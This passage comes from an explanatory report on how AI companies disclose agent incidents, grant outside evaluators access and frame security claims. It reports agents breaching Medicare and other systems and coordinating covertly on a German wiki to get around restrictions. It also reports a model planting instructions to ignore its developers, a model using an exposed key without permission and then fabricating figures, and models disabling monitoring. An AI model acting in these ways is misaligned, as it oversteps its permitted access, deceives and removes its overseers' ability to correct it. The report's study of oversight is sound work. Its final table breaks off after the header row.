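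The government was also slow. OpenAI had sent its email to a public tip address that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days later. Some officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

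### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents began using it to exchange messages, including some about how to get around restrictions. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, dates their first posts to 24 May. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and the site's operator spent hours cleaning up.

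The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the edits in late August and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by CTech. If so, this is the clearest case of a company knowing about an incident and not disclosing it. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

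OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in the report on that attack. But the August report also describes attacks on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, partly "to provide a more complete account", and some activity in May that OpenAI had no evidence was connected. It could easily have included a sentence about the wiki.

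OpenAI also faced an allegation that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating. The company called this false, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union's questions, and whether this showed that disclosure should be mandatory. The wiki case alone does not prove that OpenAI misled Congress.

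Within days, researchers found at least ten more sites with similar traces. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The owner of a small hobby site is much less able than a government to demand an explanation.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for speaking first, but the earliest breach was by then at least three months old and had happened well before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face made such incidents a public issue.

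Google confirmed an incident from May only in September, after press reports. It is unclear when either company discovered what its agents had done, and that date matters most for judging them. If Google learned of its incident in September, its monitoring had failed for months, but if it had known since May, it had kept quiet until journalists forced the issue. Requiring companies to publish the date they discovered an incident alongside the date it happened would settle such questions easily, though outsiders would still have to trust the discovery date.

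The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

### OpenAI's reporting scheme

On 16 September OpenAI published six previously undisclosed cases of AI misbehaviour and a voluntary scheme for reporting future ones. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions into 27 of its own summaries, including an instruction to ignore messages from its developers. Another model used someone's exposed access key without permission to look for a Californian county's earnings figures, and made the figures up when it still couldn't find them. In other cases, models put files on public websites without asking. None of the cases had serious consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

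OpenAI had known about most of the incidents for weeks or months before the public did. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 9 August, 9 July and, for several cases, 25 May, which were 38, 69 and 114 days before the public learned of them. The delays came from OpenAI's previous preference for collecting several cases and publishing them together, not from its monitoring.

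Under the new scheme, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and senior safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks, described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. A larger investigation can take longer, particularly if it involves other organisations.

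The scheme covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident qualifies even if it happened only once and harmed nobody, whereas the state laws on incident reporting cover only a narrow class of serious events. OpenAI also promises to publish before it has fully fixed the problem. Under the twelve-day limit, it would have had to publish a case discovered on 25 May by 10 June, assuming the limit runs from discovery. If it runs only from when staff assign a track, slow sorting could delay publication by weeks without outsiders knowing.

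The main weakness is that there is no firm deadline for disclosing incidents that affect outsiders. The Medicare breach would almost certainly have gone on the slowest track. OpenAI had already told the Australian government about the breach when it published the six milder cases, and the public learned of it eight days later from Albanese. There was a decent reason to wait, since announcing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it can invite further attacks. A better rule would set a deadline of a few days for warning the affected organisation and a later one for telling the public.

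OpenAI also decides which incidents qualify, and the scheme has no penalty for leaving one out. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The scheme still gives employees and journalists a standard to hold OpenAI to, which they did not have when the wiki story broke. In October OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which models had disabled monitoring systems while working on tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

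### The dismissed researchers

Employees often know about an incident long before outsiders do. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined the attack.

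OpenAI fired three safety researchers after searching for the source of a leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the search to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, a design that reportedly makes some of the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The company suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

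OpenAI says the three safety researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went "beyond what's outlined" in an open letter the researchers had published, but did not say what they had done. Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not authorised the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

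The researchers deny leaking secrets, and so does Greenblatt. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to the letter quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

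Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, as does Anthropic, which lets its staff share most information with METR but excludes model architectures. OpenAI also has an ordinary reason to keep personnel matters private. But its explanation is too vague to check, and the disappearing messages may have removed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or supported the company. People have therefore judged the dispute largely by reputation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers, as he would expect given the company's record. That record includes dismissing another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak that he also disputed.

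The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside reviewers, even if OpenAI was justified. Colleagues know that three people who dealt with such reviewers lost their jobs, but not exactly which rule they broke. Wang said she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". California's whistleblower law might not protect such conversations. OpenAI could reduce the problem, without revealing anything about its models, by publishing what its staff may tell reviewers and through which channels.

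The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce its work with METR. This had not happened by late October, when the company said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, the other organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack.

### What case reports cannot show

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. OpenAI said its six reports did not indicate how frequent such behaviour was, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI searched "billions" of training and test runs for past incidents. Six cases would be a tiny fraction of those runs, but the search may have missed many others, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

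Incident counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI may account for most of the incidents in the table because it controls its agents badly, or because it ran more of them, searched its records more thoroughly or attracted more attention from outside researchers after July. Ranking companies by number of incidents would favour those that never looked through their old logs.

The incidents that outsiders discover are also unrepresentative. The wiki agents left thousands of messages on a public page. An agent that copied a few files from a private company's server might leave no trace visible to anyone but the victim or the developer. When Anthropic left a safety filter off its contractor system for most of a year, no outsider could have noticed.

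Public incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, and at least three of its entries cover the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone counting entries would find three incidents instead of one, and could conclude that agents were taking over websites three years before they did.

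"We have no idea how much is out there," one of the Nightingale researchers told Reuters. Researchers could estimate the number of affected websites with the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's search found 40 affected websites and an independent search found 20, including 10 that OpenAI had also found. The independent search would have found a quarter of the sites OpenAI knew about. If it had also found a quarter of all affected sites, the total would be about 80. The two searches together found 50, so about 30 would remain unknown.

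The real total would probably be higher, because both searches would tend to find the busiest and most public sites. But even a rough minimum would be more informative than another list of examples. To calculate it, OpenAI would have to let an outsider compare its list with their own, though it would not have to publish the sites' names.

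## Reviews by outsiders with access inside the companies

Since late 2025 a few AI companies have let outsiders examine internal records and other unpublished material. Most of those outsiders work for METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks. The terms have varied widely, even between METR's reviews of the same company.

| Review | Access | Time | What the company can change or block | What the public gets |
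|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, February–March 2026 | Best internal models and non-public information | One month | Its own non-public information; it could also leave silently | A report on the industry |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | Sensitive information, without the reviewers saying so | A broad summary |
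| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Records of the agents' activity | Six days on site | Non-public information | A redacted report |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, through the API | 10 business days | Any of the text, subject to METR's approval | A summary in the system card |
| METR on one section of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | – | Everything, including publication | The review, without redactions |
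| METR on Anthropic's rate of progress, August–October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Any non-public information, but METR could say so | A heavily redacted report |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | – | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Reports to come |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models, data and staff | Four months | Confidential information, but Apollo can explain the effect | Two reports to come |

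In most of these cases the company picked the reviewer. METR designed the four-company exercise, but each company decided whether to take part. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk and relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. A company therefore can't withhold a fee from METR, but it can withdraw the access and tokens METR needs.

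The same reviewer can be much more independent in one review than in another. METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 partway through its 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final wording. METR saw far more information in the longer study and wrote its own conclusions.

### Checking the company's own argument

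METR's early reviews examined Anthropic's reasoning. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covered Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March, again with access to the unredacted version. A reviewer with both versions can tell whether the redacted passages matter, which the public cannot do.

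METR's May 2026 review is a good example of what this access can achieve. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

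METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. An attentive reader of the public report could have noticed some of these weaknesses, but probably not the miscounted answer. METR published its review of the original report alongside a review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

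Anthropic's argument depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR found the argument weak but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic redact or veto their text. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about this review, but a veto can influence what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it. Readers also have no way of knowing about a review that a company blocked.

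### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR gathered its own evidence instead of grading a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard for the company to deal with. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

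The exercise covered each company's internal use of models during a set period, whether or not the company released one, so it could include models without a system card. Each company could decide which non-public information about itself METR could include in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself.

Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing METR's findings. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this was a subjective decision.

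METR is unusually frank that it accepted these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies. That need affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, as a careful newspaper editor might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a greater loss, especially to customers who want to choose a careful developer.

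### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's longest study of a single company ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

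Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code changes and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, according to the extracts Mowshowitz reproduces. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR believed that the two employees who worked most closely with it knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this acceleration. Their help must have made the study much better, but it also meant that METR learned how to interpret the data partly from the company it was assessing.

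METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

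The index has weaknesses that the confidence interval does not capture. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, very tentatively, that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 without it. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI would have added about 0.24. METR's findings are consistent with either pace, so they support the claim that AI is speeding up this research much better than they support any exact figure.

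Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. The higher and lower estimates can be compatible. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for computers to finish experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

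METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers can't judge how close METR came to the opposite view.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with what it had seen inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR added that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This criticism was awkward for Anthropic, which was planning to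 sell shares to the public later that month and whose chief executive had called for a slower pace. It is therefore some evidence that METR could publish conclusions Anthropic would not have chosen.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material.

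METR used that right in several places. It warns readers about the redactions at the top of the published report, and lists in a table important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Where a gap affects the argument, METR describes it in the text as far as it can. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but METR says its descriptions cover all those that mattered to its conclusions. American state laws let companies explain their own redactions, whereas here the explanation came from a reviewer who had read the missing passages.

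Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that he agreed with many of them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

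His argument is reasonable if the missing passages explain which techniques work, but weaker if they contain only totals or trends, which would help rivals less. Readers can't tell which they contain. METR could, but the rights it lists for this study did not include publicly arguing that a particular redaction was unjustified. Anthropic's safety reason also matches its commercial interest.

The report is redacted, but METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so readers can treat "about twice as fast" as its honest opinion. METR seems to have changed its mind during the study, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration. That would make the conclusion more persuasive than if the team had found what it expected.

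METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so it would be a mistake to treat the redactions as hidden proof. Mowshowitz, however, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. The advice from Milgrom's theory, to assume the worst about anything missing, is also hard to apply, because faster progress might please investors and alarm regulators, and so it is not obvious what Anthropic would want to hide.

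Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models, providing some related evidence that outsiders can check by testing the models themselves. But results from public models alone cannot settle the question, because the acceleration is clearest when unreleased models are included.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) why a reviewer's opinion is not enough. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with an agreed standard, so a reader who knows the standard can understand a one-line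 verdict. METR had no such standard for research acceleration. Another competent team might have estimated 1.4 or 2.5 from the same data, and readers would need the evidence to decide between the estimates.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members of Congress could then question METR's reasoning without giving rivals a roadmap, as long as nobody leaked it.

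### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei and Altman had both promised more independence than METR had in that study. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators working inside Anthropic should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies worried that an evaluator might take trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in at least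 some of its talks.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This reply partly confirms the story, since the right to approve a report is editorial control. Anthropic's reason was that new evaluators first need to learn how its models work. That would justify correcting their mistakes, but not blocking their conclusions.

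OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its agreement for the summer review of its monitoring does not match that description. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions. The two groups found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They expected future reviews to be more transparent.

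Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They want control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord requires independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, so companies and evaluators have to negotiate these conditions case by case.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, the same week as the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun working with "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six of them have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk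 to them as they would to alignment colleagues.

Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Under the terms of the November report, METR could only point out that material was missing. The new terms are better because a company that redacts too much risks public criticism from a respected reviewer.

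Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

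The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. An evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, which will decide whether it moves up a level. Readers of SecureBio's review should therefore know which level it worked at.

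It is unclear how narrow the permitted redactions are. A Reuters article carried by NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR cannot see. TechCrunch, as relayed by UA.News, says Anthropic can have them removed from a report. METR may miss a risk without realising it if it cannot see the architecture, but if it is only barred from publishing those details, its conclusions can at least take them into account.

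The November redactions don't show how the new agreement will work, because that study, according to McCandlish, began well before the agreement and was separate from it. But when Anthropic announced the agreement, it gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot share publicly. If those count as narrow categories, METR's next report on the speed of progress could have as many gaps as the last.

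### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and monitoring tools, depending on what each assessment needs.

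Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
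- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

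Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training by analysing what happens inside its models. This is less like an audit, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them. OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, which summarises a report in The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may do excellent work, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent judge, because it has a commercial reason to please OpenAI and one of OpenAI's rivals has invested in it.

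In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that exposed the German wiki incident, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

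Apollo's terms support her criticism. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy matters at OpenAI, which had just dismissed three safety researchers, including its main technical contact with METR. An employee with a serious concern may well decide not to approach an assessor who has to tell the company.

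Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal company statement. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, much as they do when METR describes redactions, but not what the employee said.

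The terms have some strengths. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. It may produce clearer answers than a team with wider access and no fixed question, because four specific claims are easier to assess properly than a whole company.

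OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. On the published terms, he and Von Arx are right that OpenAI has not yet kept that promise, though it still could, since this is only the first phase.

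### Small teams that need to be invited back

*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes two security consultants on METR's team at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

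A team of six can check a company's claims about common events quite well, but it is unlikely to find rare ones by reading a random sample. Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Suppose METR's team reads 600 of them, chosen at random. If the software wrongly flagged about 5%, the team can estimate that error rate to within about two percentage points. But if only one flagged transcript in 10,000 shows something serious, there is only about a 6% chance that the sample contains one. To find rare events, the team needs tips from employees or a way to search all the records, so limits on conversations and Slack matter a great deal.

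A small team can also miss what the company hasn't given it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Reviewers can't count on always noticing such gaps. Readers would learn more from an explanation of how the reviewers checked that the records were complete than from the number of days they spent in the building.

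The same investigation shows how the need for future access can influence a report. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

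Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it cannot do this work without access, which looks like a kind of operational dependence. It has still published conclusions that companies would not have liked, most clearly in its May and November reviews of Anthropic. METR also admits to compromises, which makes it more credible than a reviewer who claimed to have made none. But readers cannot see any criticisms that METR decided not to make.

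Reviewers would be in a stronger position if companies could not stop inviting them, and Illinois's compulsory audits will partly achieve this. A company could still replace its auditor the next year if it disliked the findings, but it could no longer avoid criticism by refusing access to every reviewer.

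## Security claims that outsiders can check

An outside reviewer needs a precise claim to check as well as good access. A company can say "we protect our model weights" whether it only keeps its servers in a locked room or could hold off a foreign intelligence service. Cotra complains that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. This applies to much of what they say about security, and giving reviewers more access will not make those claims more precise.

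### Turning a promise into a claim

To make a promise checkable, a company has to state which systems the promise covers, how long it lasts, and what kind of attacker or failure it covers. The company also has to name in advance a finding that it would accept as proof that the promise was false. The table gives these details for six common promises. Its numbers are illustrative, except for 10^26 operations, which is the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

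| Promise | Precise claim | Evidence | Checker | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We protect our model weights | Ten professional hackers with $1 million and several months could not copy the weights of any unreleased model, and nor could one employee acting alone | Records of who can reach the weights, limits on outgoing data, results of staged thefts | Security testers with permission to attack | A tester or a lone employee gets a copy out |
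| We monitor internal use | Monitors check 99% of agents' actions across all internal systems within a minute, and catch 90% of the bad ones | Counts of all actions, and results from planted bad actions | Embedded evaluators who plant the actions without warning | A large system with no monitor, or a catch rate below 90% |
| The model we tested is the one we deploy | The weights, filters and standing instructions in use today match those we tested for the system card | Digital fingerprints of each part, signed by the servers' chips | Auditors, and customers' own software | A server with a different fingerprint |
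| We declare large training runs | The regulator's list includes every run above 10^26 operations | Chip inventories, job records, electricity use | A regulator or auditor who can visit data centres | A run above the threshold that is not on the list |
| We report incidents | We warn any organisation whose systems our agents enter without permission within 72 hours of our first alert | Times of alerts, and copies of the warnings | An auditor, and the organisations affected | A warning that arrived late or never |
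| We keep customers' prompts private | None of our staff can read prompts on this service | The published server software, and signed proof that the servers run it | Customers' devices and independent researchers | Software that stores prompts or sends them elsewhere |

A precise claim can be nearly worthless if it covers too few systems. Anthropic's safety filter was off on its contractor system for most of a year, but a claim about monitoring on "our most-used internal platform" would have stayed true.

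Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may test a well-behaved flagship model but not a riskier internal one. The company may loosen a filter or add a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe on their own may become unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public API well but leave its training servers exposed. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

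Claims also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways to get past its safeguards. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and arrangements such as board oversight change slowest. A claim about a filter might therefore need a fresh check every few weeks, while one about who can halt a release might stay current for a year.

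Companies have a reason to keep their security claims vague, since precise claims are easier to disprove. Under SB 53, they can also be fined for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large customers could push them to be more precise by writing specific security claims into their contracts.

### Protected against whom?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a company's model weights. It proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

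| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
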